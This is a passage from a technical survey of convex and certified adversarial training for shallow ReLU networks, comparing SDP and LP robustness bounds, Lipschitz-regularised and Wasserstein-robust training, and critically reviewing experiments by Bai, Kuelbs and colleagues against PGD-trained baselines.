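Computing $G$ resembles the maximum cut problem, so they relax it in the way that Goemans and Williamson relaxed maximum cut in 1995, by replacing numbers with vectors:

$$B=\max\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_ju_{ji}\;p_i\cdot(p_0+q_j),$$

where $p_0$, the $p_i$ and the $q_j$ are vectors of length at most one. This is a semidefinite program in the matrix of their inner products. Since ordinary numbers are a special case, $B$ is at least $G$, and the margin at every permitted perturbation is at least $yf(x)-\epsilon B$. $B$ depends only on the weights, so one SDP per pair of classes covers all inputs.

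A misprint in the paper's matrix pairs the constant $p_0$ with the hidden units instead of the input coordinates. For $f(x)=(x_1-x_2)_+$, the printed version bounds the change in output by $\epsilon$, but an attacker can change the output by $2\epsilon$.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compute a separate bound for each input. Over the box around $x$, the weighted sum of unit $j$ ranges from $\ell_j=u_j\cdot x-\epsilon\|u_j\|_1$ to $h_j=u_j\cdot x+\epsilon\|u_j\|_1$. If this range includes zero, the ReLU lies between two parallel lines:

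$$r_jz\;\le\;(z)_+\;\le\;r_j(z-\ell_j),\qquad r_j=\frac{h_j}{h_j-\ell_j}.$$

For a unit that cannot switch, $r_j$ is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. Using the lower line where $y\alpha_j$ is positive and the upper line where it is negative makes the bound linear in the perturbation, so the dual norm gives

$$yf(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_j y\alpha_jr_j\,u_j\cdot x-\epsilon\Bigl\|\sum_j\alpha_jr_ju_j\Bigr\|_1-\sum_{j}|\alpha_j|\,r_j|\ell_j| ,$$

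where the last sum runs over the units that can switch and have negative $y\alpha_j$. Wong and Kolter derive this formula from a linear program (LP) that also uses $(z)_+\ge0$ and $(z)_+\ge z$ and can be tighter. The formula takes only one extra backward pass once the ranges are known, and they extend it to deeper networks layer by layer.

If no unit can switch, the last sum is zero and the formula becomes the exact worst margin in the convex adversarial program. Otherwise, either bound can be tighter. The table gives the guaranteed worst margin for the three-unit network $1-(x)_+-3(-x)_+$ at $x=0.1$ with $\epsilon=0.5$, and for the network $1-|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|$ at the origin with $\epsilon=0.25$, both with label $+1$.

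| Worst margin | Three-unit network | Network with two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| LP bound | −0.2 | 0 |
| SDP bound | −0.6 | 0.29 |
| Adding up each unit's worst change | −1.1 | −1 |

### Training against the bounds

Raghunathan and colleagues add $B$ for each pair of classes to the training loss as a penalty. To avoid solving an SDP at every step, they use its dual, in which any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound on $B$. They train the multipliers together with the weights by stochastic gradient descent, so each step only requires computing the top eigenvectors of a few matrices. Wong and Kolter put their bound inside the loss at each training point and also use stochastic gradients.

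In both methods, bounding the effect of an attack on a given network is a convex problem, but choosing the weights is not, so training can produce a poor network. The bound is still valid for whatever network training produces, on test inputs as well as training inputs.

With 500 hidden units on MNIST and $\epsilon=0.1$, Raghunathan and colleagues compared networks trained with the two methods:

| Training method | Test error under PGD | SDP bound on error | LP bound on error |
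|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is informative only for the network trained against it. A network of the same size trained with PGD had an error of 11% under PGD attack, but its SDP bound was far higher. The attack results suggest this network is more robust than either certified network. Computing the SDP bounds for a network not trained against them took about eight hours.

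The gap between the error PGD causes and the guaranteed bound can be much smaller. Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to recognise human activities from smartphone data. At $\epsilon=0.05$, PGD caused an error of 21.52%, and the bound guaranteed that no attack could cause more than 21.90%. Robust training raised the clean error from 4.95% to 7.80%. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later introduced a tighter SDP that gives meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

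### Relaxing the attack or restricting the network

Like the convex adversarial program, certified training gives an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training. It searches all networks, but it overestimates their losses and may not find the best one.

In the earlier nine-point example, the convex adversarial program excludes a nine-unit network. At a Euclidean attack radius of 0.4, Wong and Kolter's formula, with Euclidean norms in place of the sums of absolute values, guarantees that this network has a margin of at least 1 at all nine points. The certificate is therefore tight enough for this network, but gradient training would still have to find it.

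The SDP bound could also become part of a convex training problem. This is an original suggestion and has had no test on real data. $B$ depends on the weights only through the products $\alpha_ju_j$, which are the vectors $v_i$ and $-w_i$ of the standard convex program. It is a maximum of functions that are linear in these vectors, so it is convex in them. One can therefore solve

$$\min_{v,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\bigl(1-y_k\,s_k\cdot x_k+\epsilon B(v,w)\bigr)_+ +\beta\sum_i\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$

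under the ordinary activation constraints, which apply to the clean inputs only. Units may now switch inside the perturbation sets, and the optimum is still an upper bound on that of adversarial training for a wide enough network.

For the nine points, take the Euclidean version of $B$, in which the squared lengths of $p_1,\dots,p_d$ add up to at most one, and consider

$$f(x)=-16.9+14\sum_{k=1}^8(p_k\cdot x)_+ ,$$

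where the $p_k$ are again the points on the circle. Every clean margin is about 16.9. $B$ is about 39.6, so an attacker with radius 0.4 can lower a margin by at most 15.84. All nine margins stay above 1 and the robust hinge loss is zero, whereas the convex adversarial program cannot get below $2/9$.

The drawback is that a single slope bound applies to the whole input space, so a steep region anywhere increases the penalty at every training point. The SDP also gains a row for every pattern and sign, which limits the number of patterns a solver could handle.

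### Limiting the slope of a trained network

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, also penalise a bound on the slope, but they start from a network that some other method has already trained. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }x' .$$

A Euclidean perturbation of length $r$ can change the output by at most $Lr$. Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so they use an upper bound that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors without their offsets, and let $T$ be a diagonal matrix of non-negative multipliers. Then $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on $L$ if

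$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&U^\top T&0\\TU&-2T&\alpha\\0&\alpha^\top&-1\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

meaning that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues.

To see why, suppose the input changes by $\Delta x$, which changes the units' weighted sums by $\Delta z$, their outputs by $\Delta h$ and the network's output by $\Delta f$. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its weighted sum and by no more, so $\Delta h_j(\Delta z_j-\Delta h_j)\ge0$ for every unit. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the vector $(\Delta x,\Delta h,\Delta f)$ gives

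$$-\rho\|\Delta x\|_2^2+2\sum_jT_{jj}\,\Delta h_j(\Delta z_j-\Delta h_j)+(\Delta f)^2\le0 .$$

The middle term is nonnegative, so $|\Delta f|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2$. For the two-unit network $|x|$, the best bound is $\sqrt\rho=1$, which is exact, whereas adding the absolute slopes of the units would give 2.

Yin and Lesage-Landry want to minimise half the total squared error plus $\beta_2\rho$, where $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $T$ fixed, the matrix condition is linear in the weights and in $\rho$, but the error is not convex in the weights. Fixing the activation patterns and the output weights makes the predictions linear in the hidden weights, which gives the following procedure:

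1. Train a network by any method, and record its activation patterns on the training inputs and its output weights.
2. Hold all the weights fixed and find the $T$ that gives the smallest $\rho$. This is an SDP.
3. Hold $T$, the patterns and the output weights fixed, and minimise the objective over the hidden weights and $\rho$. This is also an SDP.
4. Return to step 2 for a chosen number of rounds.

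The objective cannot increase. Step 2 leaves the error unchanged and can only lower $\rho$. In step 3, the current network satisfies all the constraints, so the optimum is at least as good. The objective is also never negative, so its values converge.

However, the procedure may not reach the global optimum, because it never changes the patterns or the output weights. Suppose the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have targets $1$, $0$ and $1$, and every hidden unit of the starting network is active on all three. Every later network is then affine on these points, so its objective is at least $1/3$. The network $|x|$ fits the targets exactly, and its objective is only $\beta_2$. Yin and Lesage-Landry say that they aim to improve a given network rather than solve the original problem globally.

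Unlike the convex adversarial program, their SDP lets units switch arbitrarily close to a training point. It also keeps repeated activation patterns, because merging two units with the same pattern never raises the ordinary objective but can raise the Lipschitz-regularised one.

### The regression tests

Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the method on four public datasets from the UCI repository (solar, machine, servo and wine) and on an artificial problem based on the Rastrigin function, which has many local minima. All networks had 100 hidden units. The starting networks came from SGD, from PGD training, or from an earlier ADMM method for the same Lipschitz-regularised problem. They ran ten trials for each setting and measured the mean squared error on test data without an attack and under PGD attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2.

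Their method was the only one to achieve the lowest median error at all three attack sizes on any dataset. It did so on machine when starting from any of the three networks (SGD, PGD or ADMM), on solar only from PGD and ADMM, on wine only from SGD and ADMM, and on servo only from SGD. They report no such result on Rastrigin.

A separate experiment measured the training objective using either all 100 patterns of the trained network or a random 50 of them. Both signs of output weight were allowed for each of the 50, which also gives 100 units. The table shows the average change from the starting network, which was trained with SGD for weight decay and with ADMM for the Lipschitz penalty.

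| Dataset | Weight decay, all patterns | Weight decay, random half | Lipschitz penalty, all patterns | Lipschitz penalty, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | −24% | −14% | −6% | +27% |
| Machine | −10% | −6% | −7% | +10% |
| Solar | −4% | +3% | −4% | +4% |
| Rastrigin | −4% | +13% | −4% | +109% |
| Wine | −2% | +76% | −6% | +102% |

The theory guarantees the improvements with all patterns, so only their sizes are informative, and most are modest. The results for the random half support Yin and Lesage-Landry's criticism of earlier convex programs, including the one by Bai and colleagues. They argue that a program's result depends heavily on which patterns it includes, can be much worse than what SGD finds, and is not guaranteed to be better. Their test is indirect, though, because it drew patterns from a trained network instead of from random Gaussian vectors.

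Taking the patterns from a trained network would not give the convex adversarial program the same guarantee. The guarantee requires the starting network to satisfy the program's constraints, so none of its units may switch on or off inside the box around a training point. Raghunathan and colleagues found that their networks were not linear over the whole box around an input at the attack sizes they used. If the starting network breaks the constraints, the program may return a worse network.

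### Robustness to errors in the dataset

An attacker could also have one budget for the whole dataset. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024) train against the worst probability distribution within a set distance of the training data. They use the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can move every sample by $\epsilon$, or move one of $n$ samples by $n\epsilon$ and leave the rest alone.

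They apply this distance to expanded samples instead of the raw inputs. For $P$ sampled patterns with diagonal entries $d_{ik}$, the expanded sample is

$$\hat z_k=\bigl(d_{1k}x_k,\dots,d_{Pk}x_k,\;d_{1k}x_k,\dots,d_{Pk}x_k,\;y_k\bigr).$$

The vector $\hat z_k$ contains two copies of the input $x_k$ for every active pattern, blocks of zeros for the inactive ones, and the target value. With $\theta=(v_1,\dots,v_P,-w_1,\dots,-w_P,-1)$, the network's error at $x_k$ is $\theta\cdot\hat z_k$, so training with the absolute error becomes a linear regression with the usual activation constraints. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within $\epsilon$ of the one that gives each $\hat z_k$ probability $1/n$.

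The penalty again comes from a dual norm. Moving an expanded sample by a distance $r$ changes its absolute error by at most $r\|\theta\|_*$, so an average movement of $\epsilon$ raises the mean error by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The attacker can achieve this by moving every sample by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases its error fastest. The worst mean error is therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n|s_k\cdot x_k-y_k|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

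If movement is measured by the sum of absolute values, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest absolute entry of $\theta$. For Euclidean movement, it is $\sqrt{1+\sum_i(\|v_i\|_2^2+\|w_i\|_2^2)}$, where the 1 appears because the attacker may also change the target values. The norm is outside the loss because the budget is shared, as in Xu and colleagues' robust problem for linear classifiers.

Once the patterns are fixed, the problem is convex, and the formula is exact for this uncertainty set. But it does not bound how much the error can rise when the raw inputs move by the same amount. The attacker on expanded samples can move each copy of an input separately, whereas changing a raw input moves all its active copies at once and may change which patterns are active. Suppose ten patterns are active on an input with one coordinate, each has $v_i=(1,0)$, and all the other vectors are zero. The network's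 slope there is 10, so moving the input by $\epsilon$ can raise the error by $10\epsilon$. If movement is measured by the sum of absolute values, the penalty is only $\epsilon$.

Pallage and Lesage-Landry tested their method on corrupted data and forecasting, not against PGD or similar attacks. They sampled four artificial functions, added noise and outliers to the training data, and tested on clean data. When up to 40% of the training samples were outliers and the validation data had none, their method performed about as well as a regularised convex network and a deep network on three functions and had the lowest error on the fourth. When the validation data also had outliers, its error was low but not always the lowest.

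They also predicted the hourly energy use of 16 buildings in Montréal. Their network had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical forecasting method, on 10 of the 16. Convex training let them require non-negative predictions on the training data, which reduced the number of negative predictions on test data from 2,277 to 1,431.

They calculate how far a small input change can move the output, which is the closest they come to an adversarial test. On two UCI datasets, a larger $\epsilon$ in training generally made the network more stable, but the lowest test errors came with little regularisation. On one dataset, the worst change in output reached the millions when regularisation was weak.

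Part of this instability may come from testing the solution as a gated ReLU network instead of converting it to a ReLU network. In the gated network, the random vectors that produced the patterns decide when each unit is active, so the output can jump. For example, suppose the random vector $(1,0.5)$ produced the pattern for $v=(2,0)$ in the earlier three-point solution. As $x$ rises past $-0.5$, this unit's output jumps from 0 to $-1$, while the corresponding ReLU unit stays at 0. Pallage and Lesage-Landry write that the two forms agree on unseen inputs if the network is wide enough and the sample includes the optimal patterns, but this example shows that they can differ. Repeating the stability calculation on the recovered ReLU networks would show how much of the instability comes from these jumps.

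## Comparisons with gradient-based adversarial training

Bai and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from ships in small CIFAR-10 images, using either the convex adversarial program or gradient-based adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, the convex network classified 66.8% of test images correctly and the PGD-trained network 62.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that convex training can produce the more robust network, but the gradient baseline seems to have been weak. Kuelbs and colleagues report a much larger advantage on a deep network, but they did not compare it with PGD training.

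### Birds against ships

Bai and colleagues used 600 images, each shrunk to 7×7 pixels in three colours (147 numbers). In the 2021 preprint, the categories are "the second class and the eighth class", which are birds and ships if one counts from zero. The attack limit of $\epsilon=10$ is slightly larger than the 8 that Mądry and colleagues used. It makes sense only for pixels that run from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the attacker could turn any image into any other.

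Shrinking the images does not make the test easier. If each pixel value in a small image is an average of original pixel values, an attacker who changes every original value by at most 10 changes each average by at most 10. A classifier that shrinks its input first is therefore at least as robust on full-size images as on the small ones.

All methods used $\beta=10^{-4}$ and the hinge loss. The convex programs had 36 sampled activation patterns, so their networks had at most 72 hidden units. The table gives averages over seven runs.

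| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% | 0.3146 |
| Ordinary, convex | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% | 0.0069 |
| Adversarial, gradient with FGSM | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% | 0.8370 |
| Adversarial, gradient with PGD | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% | 0.8220 |
| Adversarial, convex | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% | 0.6511 |

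The objectives in the first two rows contain the ordinary loss and the others contain the robust loss, so they are comparable only within each group.

The convex network did best of the three adversarially trained networks in every column. Its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than the PGD-trained network's on clean images and 4.4 points higher under PGD attack. The standard deviation of accuracy under PGD across runs was 0.49 points for the convex network and 0.20 for the PGD-trained one, so the 4.4-point gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

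FGSM training was far less consistent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points under PGD attack. The convex network's average was only 1.2 standard deviations above the FGSM average, so the best of the seven FGSM runs may have matched it.

The percentages suggest that the test set contained 2,000 images, the number of bird and ship images in the CIFAR-10 test set. With that many images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one percentage point, which is too small to explain a gap of 4.4 points. The choice of training images could matter more. The small standard deviations suggest that all seven runs used the same 600 of the 10,000 bird and ship images available for training, and a different 600 might give a different gap.

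### What the lower objective shows

As noted earlier, the convex program's lower objective proves that PGD training missed the optimum. An imperfect attack can only have made the value of 0.8220 too low, so

$$\text{true optimum}\;\le\;0.6511\;<\;0.8220\;\le\;\text{objective of the PGD-trained network}.$$

The PGD-trained network was thus at least 0.17 above the optimum, provided that it had as many hidden units as the convex solution.

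The comparison cannot establish that gradient training has to fail on this problem. In ordinary training, without an attacker, gradient training stopped at an objective of 0.3146, about 45 times the 0.0069 that the convex program reached. A network with 147 inputs and 72 hidden units has about 10,700 weights, which is usually plenty to fit 600 images, so the high objective suggests that the gradient runs were too short or used a poor step size, even on this easier problem. The same weakness may account for much of the gap in adversarial training.

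Bai and colleagues also observed that PGD training sometimes oscillated. They take this as evidence that gradient methods are unstable, and it may be, but too large a step size also causes oscillation. They used a modified version of the public package simple-neural-networks for back-propagation. The baseline would be stronger if they reduced the step size during training, ran it until the loss stopped falling, and chose the settings on separate validation images.

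One drawback of gradient-based adversarial training is that it needs tuning. The result depends on the number of training rounds, the batch size, the step size for the weights, and the size and number of the PGD steps, and good values are hard to choose. The convex program has none of these settings, and a solver reaches the same optimum from any starting point. One must still choose $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and the number of sampled patterns, so the claim that it is "hyperparameter-free" is too strong.

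### Width and a missing linear baseline

A limit of 72 hidden units suits the convex program, which becomes much larger with every added pattern. Gradient training does not have this problem, and its search is easier in wide networks. Bai and colleagues cite a result that ordinary training with at least $2n+2$ hidden units, where $n$ is the number of training images, always has a path from any starting point to the global optimum along which the objective never rises. For 600 images this requires 1,202 units, about 17 times the width in the experiment. The result does not cover adversarial training, and gradient descent may not follow such a path. Still, a practitioner could easily train a network of that width with PGD, and the fairest comparison would give each method the width that suits it best.

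A linear classifier would also have been a useful baseline. As shown earlier, the dual-norm formula makes adversarial training of a linear classifier convex and exact. The problem here has only 148 variables, including the offset, and needs no activation patterns. The convex network may itself be close to linear, because the robust activation constraints rule out many of the sampled patterns.

The attack results fit this possibility. For a linear classifier, FGSM and PGD find the same perturbation and give the same accuracy. For the convex network, the accuracies differ by 0.14 points, or about three images in 2,000, and for the PGD-trained network by less than one image on average. Both networks therefore seem almost linear within the allowed perturbations of most test images. They could still have different slopes around different images, and a linear baseline would show whether this improves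 accuracy. If the baseline also scored about 67% under PGD, the convex program's advantage would come from solving an essentially linear problem exactly, and the hidden layer would have contributed little.

### Certified training on the same images

Bai and colleagues also trained networks with the two relaxation methods from the previous section, Wong and Kolter's LP bound and Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP bound. The LP network correctly classified 74.05% of clean images and 58.65% of PGD-perturbed images. The SDP network correctly classified 73.35% of clean images and 40.45% of perturbed ones. Both networks were less accurate than the convex network on clean and perturbed images. One iteration of either method was faster than one iteration of PGD training.

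Bai and colleagues conclude that the relaxations "can be extremely loose and unstable", but the SDP result is too poor to support this. Under PGD, the SDP network did worse than the unprotected gradient-trained network, which scored 45.60%. The SDP network's robustness setting was 0.04, and larger values made the algorithm fail. A penalty that weak may have had little effect on the network. If so, the result reflects a failed training procedure and is weak evidence of how loose the bound is.

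PGD accuracy also does not measure the main advantage of these methods, a guarantee for unseen inputs. Comparing guarantees would require computing certified accuracy on the test images for every method.

### Medical data and points in the plane

On Mammographic Masses, the medical dataset with five features, the convex program's objective was well above that of PGD training, but the accuracies were close. The table shows averages over 20 runs with $\epsilon=0.12$. Bai and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 before these runs.

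| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | CPU time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient | 81.14% | 57.83% | 52.75% | 5.0 |
| Ordinary, convex | 79.80% | 43.41% | 31.14% | 36.9 |
| Adversarial, gradient with PGD | 81.35% | 75.82% | 74.00% | 143.0 |
| Adversarial, convex | 80.00% | 75.72% | 75.68% | 38.3 |

PGD training was 1.4 points better on clean data, and the convex program was 1.7 points better under PGD attack. The 581 training cases were 70% of the data, which left about 250 for testing, so the sampling error in a single run is nearly three points. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this error, but the methods are too close to rank with confidence. The convex program's clearest advantage here is that it took about a quarter of the CPU time of PGD training. That advantage would shrink or disappear on larger problems solved with an interior-point method,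 because its computation grows much faster than that of gradient training.

The convex program's objective of 0.9663 was hardly better than that of a network that always outputs zero, even though its accuracy was 80%. This can happen because the hinge loss depends on the size of the margins, while accuracy depends only on their sign. Either most of the correct answers had margins far below 1, or a few wrong answers had very large losses.

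The test with 34 random points in the plane shows more clearly what gradient training missed, because the decision boundary is visible. Bai and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.08$ and varied the weight decay $\beta$. At $\beta=10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, the convex program separated all the boxes around the points, so a robust solution existed. PGD training did not find one. It separated most of the boxes, but all three times its boundary cut through the same box, near the point $(1,-1)$. At $\beta=10^{-2}$, the penalty smoothed both boundaries, and the convex one looked much like those from ordinary training.

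Bai and colleagues did not compare convex and gradient-based adversarial training for the squared loss. In their regression test with eight training points, they used convex programs for both adversarial and ordinary training. They ran ordinary training 100 times but adversarial training only ten times for each $\epsilon$, so the best $\epsilon$ remains quite uncertain.

### How weak attacks inflate robust accuracy

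Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an attack that works well on one network and badly on another can rank them in the wrong order.

Attacks can fail because the gradient is zero or misleading, a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. The loss can cause this problem, as the hinge loss does where it is flat. Bai and colleagues handled this case correctly by giving the flat part a tiny slope. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny slope produces a full-size step.

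The network itself can also be flat, and changing the loss does not help with that. Take the robust solution for the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$ from earlier,

$$f(x)=-1+2\,(x-0.5)_+ +2\,(-x-0.5)_+ ,$$

which is constant between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Suppose a test input at $x=0.45$ has label $-1$ and the attacker may move it by 0.6. Moving it to $1.05$ changes the output to $0.1$, which is wrong. But at $0.45$ the gradient is exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the input where it is, and so does PGD if it starts there. Both attacks report a margin of 1, although the true worst margin is $-0.1$.

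Starting PGD from the clean input could weaken the attack more on networks from the convex adversarial program than on others. The program's attack term penalises the sum of the absolute slopes at each training point, which, as in the Lasso, tends to set some slopes to exactly zero. The same slopes are zero at a nearby test input with the same active units. The attack then leaves those coordinates unchanged, or moves them in arbitrary directions because of rounding errors in the solver. Gradient training rarely produces slopes of exactly zero. Starting PGD from several random points would reduce the problem.

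Bai and colleagues' PGD attack starts from the clean input rather than a random point and takes 40 steps of size $\epsilon/30$. Each coordinate therefore needs 30 steps to reach the edge of the box. If a coordinate moves the wrong way for $k$ steps and then turns around, it can move a net $(40-2k)\epsilon/30$ in the right direction, so it reaches the correct edge only if $k$ is at most 5. An attack that starts in the wrong direction has little chance to recover, which may be another reason why FGSM and PGD gave such similar results.

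PGD training exposes a network to the kind of attack that Bai and colleagues used in the test. This should have helped the PGD-trained network, but the network trained with the convex method still performed better.

Researchers now often use AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, and count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) ran it on CIFAR-10 networks with 100 iterations and five restarts. This allows up to 2,000 iterations per image, 50 times as many as in the test of birds against ships. Robey compared it with his own attack, which used only 30 iterations and a single start.

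For networks this small, one can also calculate a lower bound on robust accuracy. Wong and Kolter's formula gives a guaranteed margin for any test image directly from the weights. The PGD-trained network averages 62.44% accuracy under PGD attack, so its average robust accuracy is at most 62.44%. If the formula guaranteed correct answers for the convex network on a larger share of the test images, the convex network would certainly have higher robust accuracy. Where the formula is too loose, a solver could search the combinations of units that can switch on or off under the allowed perturbations of an image.

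### Retraining the last layers of a ResNet-18

Kuelbs and colleagues applied convex adversarial training to a deep image classifier. They replaced the last two fully connected layers of a pre-trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, with a one-hidden-layer network trained with a convex objective, and kept the earlier layers fixed. Convex methods can then work with all ten CIFAR-10 classes at full resolution, because the earlier layers do the difficult image processing.

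The experiments compared a ReLU version, trained on all 50,000 training images, with two complete ResNet-18 networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. They also included a ReLU and a quadratic version of the last layers, both trained on a random 1% of the images. The attack sizes in the table are max-norm limits on changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

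| Network | Images used for the new layers | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex ReLU layers | 50,000 | 92.0% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.05% |
| SAM | none | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary training | none | 94.0% | 58.8% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| Convex quadratic layers | 500 | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Convex ReLU layers | 500 | 93.5% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

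At 8/255, the ReLU layers trained on all the images raised accuracy under attack from 17% to 40% and lost only two points on clean images. This is a large gain for retraining just the end of a network. The method should also take much less compute than PGD training, because the frozen layers process each image only once, whereas PGD training runs its attack through the whole network repeatedly.

SAM is a poor baseline for robustness because it guards against changes in the weights rather than the inputs, and is mainly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. At 8/255 it did no better than ordinary training. Kuelbs and colleagues write that their formulation is capable of "outperforming state-of-the-art adversarial training methods", but the table contains no network trained on FGSM or PGD examples. The experiment shows that convex retraining is better than no adversarial training,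 but not how it compares with gradient-based adversarial training.

Kuelbs and colleagues do not name the attack they used in this experiment. They used FGSM for the two small datasets in the same paper, so they probably used it here too. The results also suggest FGSM, because a multi-step attack of size 8/255 usually brings an undefended CIFAR-10 network close to 0% accuracy, while the ordinary network here still scored 17%. If the attack was FGSM, the 40% for the convex layers could be far above their true robust accuracy.

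Large output scores could make the attack weaker still. With cross-entropy as the attacker's loss, the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 100, and a gradient attack then leaves the image unchanged. A common check is to increase the attack size until accuracy falls to almost zero. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is failing. The convex ReLU layers lost 15.4 points of accuracy between 2/255 and 4/255, but only 12.2 between 4/255 and 8/255. FGSM alone could cause this slowdown, because its linear estimate gets worse over longer distances, so a multi-step attack would be more informative.

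### Why the amount of data mattered so much

With 500 images, the convex ReLU layers were within 0.5 points of the original network's accuracy at every attack size shown. The same method more than doubled accuracy at 8/255 with 50,000 images. Kuelbs and colleagues attribute the weak 500-image result to overfitting, since ReLU networks can fit the random features of a small sample, and they recommend quadratic activations when data are scarce.

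The penalty in Kuelbs and colleagues' training objective is another possible explanation. The robust loss is an average over the training images, but the penalty for violating the activation constraints, as printed, is a sum. With 100 times as many images, the penalty can become up to 100 times as strong relative to the loss, unless one lowers its coefficient. If both runs passed through their data equally often, the larger run also made many more weight updates. Kuelbs and colleagues could separate these effects by keeping the relative strength of the penalty and the number of updates the same in both runs.

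The results with 500 images are also weaker evidence about learning from little data than they seem. The new layers were trained on only 1% of the images, but they used features from a network that had presumably learned from the full training set. A classifier trained from scratch on 500 images would not reach 93% clean accuracy.

Retraining the layers in the same way with the attack radius set to zero would also be a useful control. Replacing the layers changes the loss, the regularisation and the size of the output scores, any of which can affect a gradient attack. Without this control, one cannot tell how much of the gain came from the adversarial part of the objective.

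### Changes in features and changes in pixels

The convex program protects the new layers against changes in their own inputs, which are the features that the frozen layers compute. For the ReLU version, Kuelbs and colleagues limited the sum of the absolute changes in these features to 40. The attacker in the test changes pixels instead. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features for an image $x$, protection in feature space covers the pixel attack only when

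$$\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|_1\le 40\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}.$$

For this to hold on every image, it is enough that the features change by at most $40\times255/8=1{,}275$ in total per unit of pixel change, but the training does not enforce this limit. The frozen layers come from a network without adversarial training, and attacks work on such networks because small pixel changes can cause large changes in deeper layers. If an attack moves the features by more than 40, the layers that follow were not trained to resist it. The program also guards against many feature changes that no change in the image could produce, which may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

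The quadratic version used a different limit, a Euclidean distance of 0.5. If the ResNet-18 has the usual 512 features at this stage, the set for the ReLU layers contains every change of Euclidean length up to $40/\sqrt{512}\approx1.77$, and so the whole set for the quadratic layers. The two versions were therefore trained against attacks of very different strength, and the activation function may not be the only reason their results with 500 images differ.

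One could easily measure how far the pixel attacks move the features of test images. If most of the successful attacks moved them by more than 40, a larger radius or more robust frozen layers would help. If successful attacks stayed within 40, the problem would be in the new layers, perhaps because the penalty did not enforce the constraints or because the protection did not carry over to test images.

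### PGD training of whole networks

PGD training perturbs the pixels and adjusts every layer. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255. The convex ReLU layers reached 40%, probably against a weaker attack, though they were part of a smaller network. By 2024, the best gradient-trained networks had passed 70% under AutoAttack at the same attack size. These networks were much larger still and trained on millions of generated images, so they needed far more computation than retraining the last layers of an existing network.

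A fair comparison would also have to account for clean accuracy. Robey trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with different weights on robustness, and found that more weight raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The convex ReLU layers kept 92.0% clean accuracy. PGD-trained networks often lose more clean accuracy than the convex layers did, so someone who needs to preserve it might still prefer the convex layers if they remained robust under AutoAttack.

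Robey also trained ResNet-18 networks with several gradient-based methods against the same 8/255 limit. These are suitable baselines for the network that Kuelbs and colleagues used, and would show how much robustness one loses by leaving the early layers unchanged. To test whether convexity itself helps, one could instead freeze the same layers and train the new ones with PGD on the features, using the same radius of 40. Both methods would then solve the same problem with the same data, and one could compare their robustness using a multi-step attack on the pixels.

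## What the best training loss says about unseen inputs

A low robust loss on the training data is useful only if it carries over to new inputs. Let $\hat L(f)$ be a network's average robust loss on the training points, and $L(f)$ its average robust loss on new inputs from the same source. Leaving weight decay aside, the robust loss of a trained network $\hat f$ splits into three parts:

$$L(\hat f)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-\hat L(\hat f)}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{\hat L(\hat f)-\min_{f\in C}\hat L(f)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\min_{f\in C}\hat L(f)}_{\text{representation}},$$

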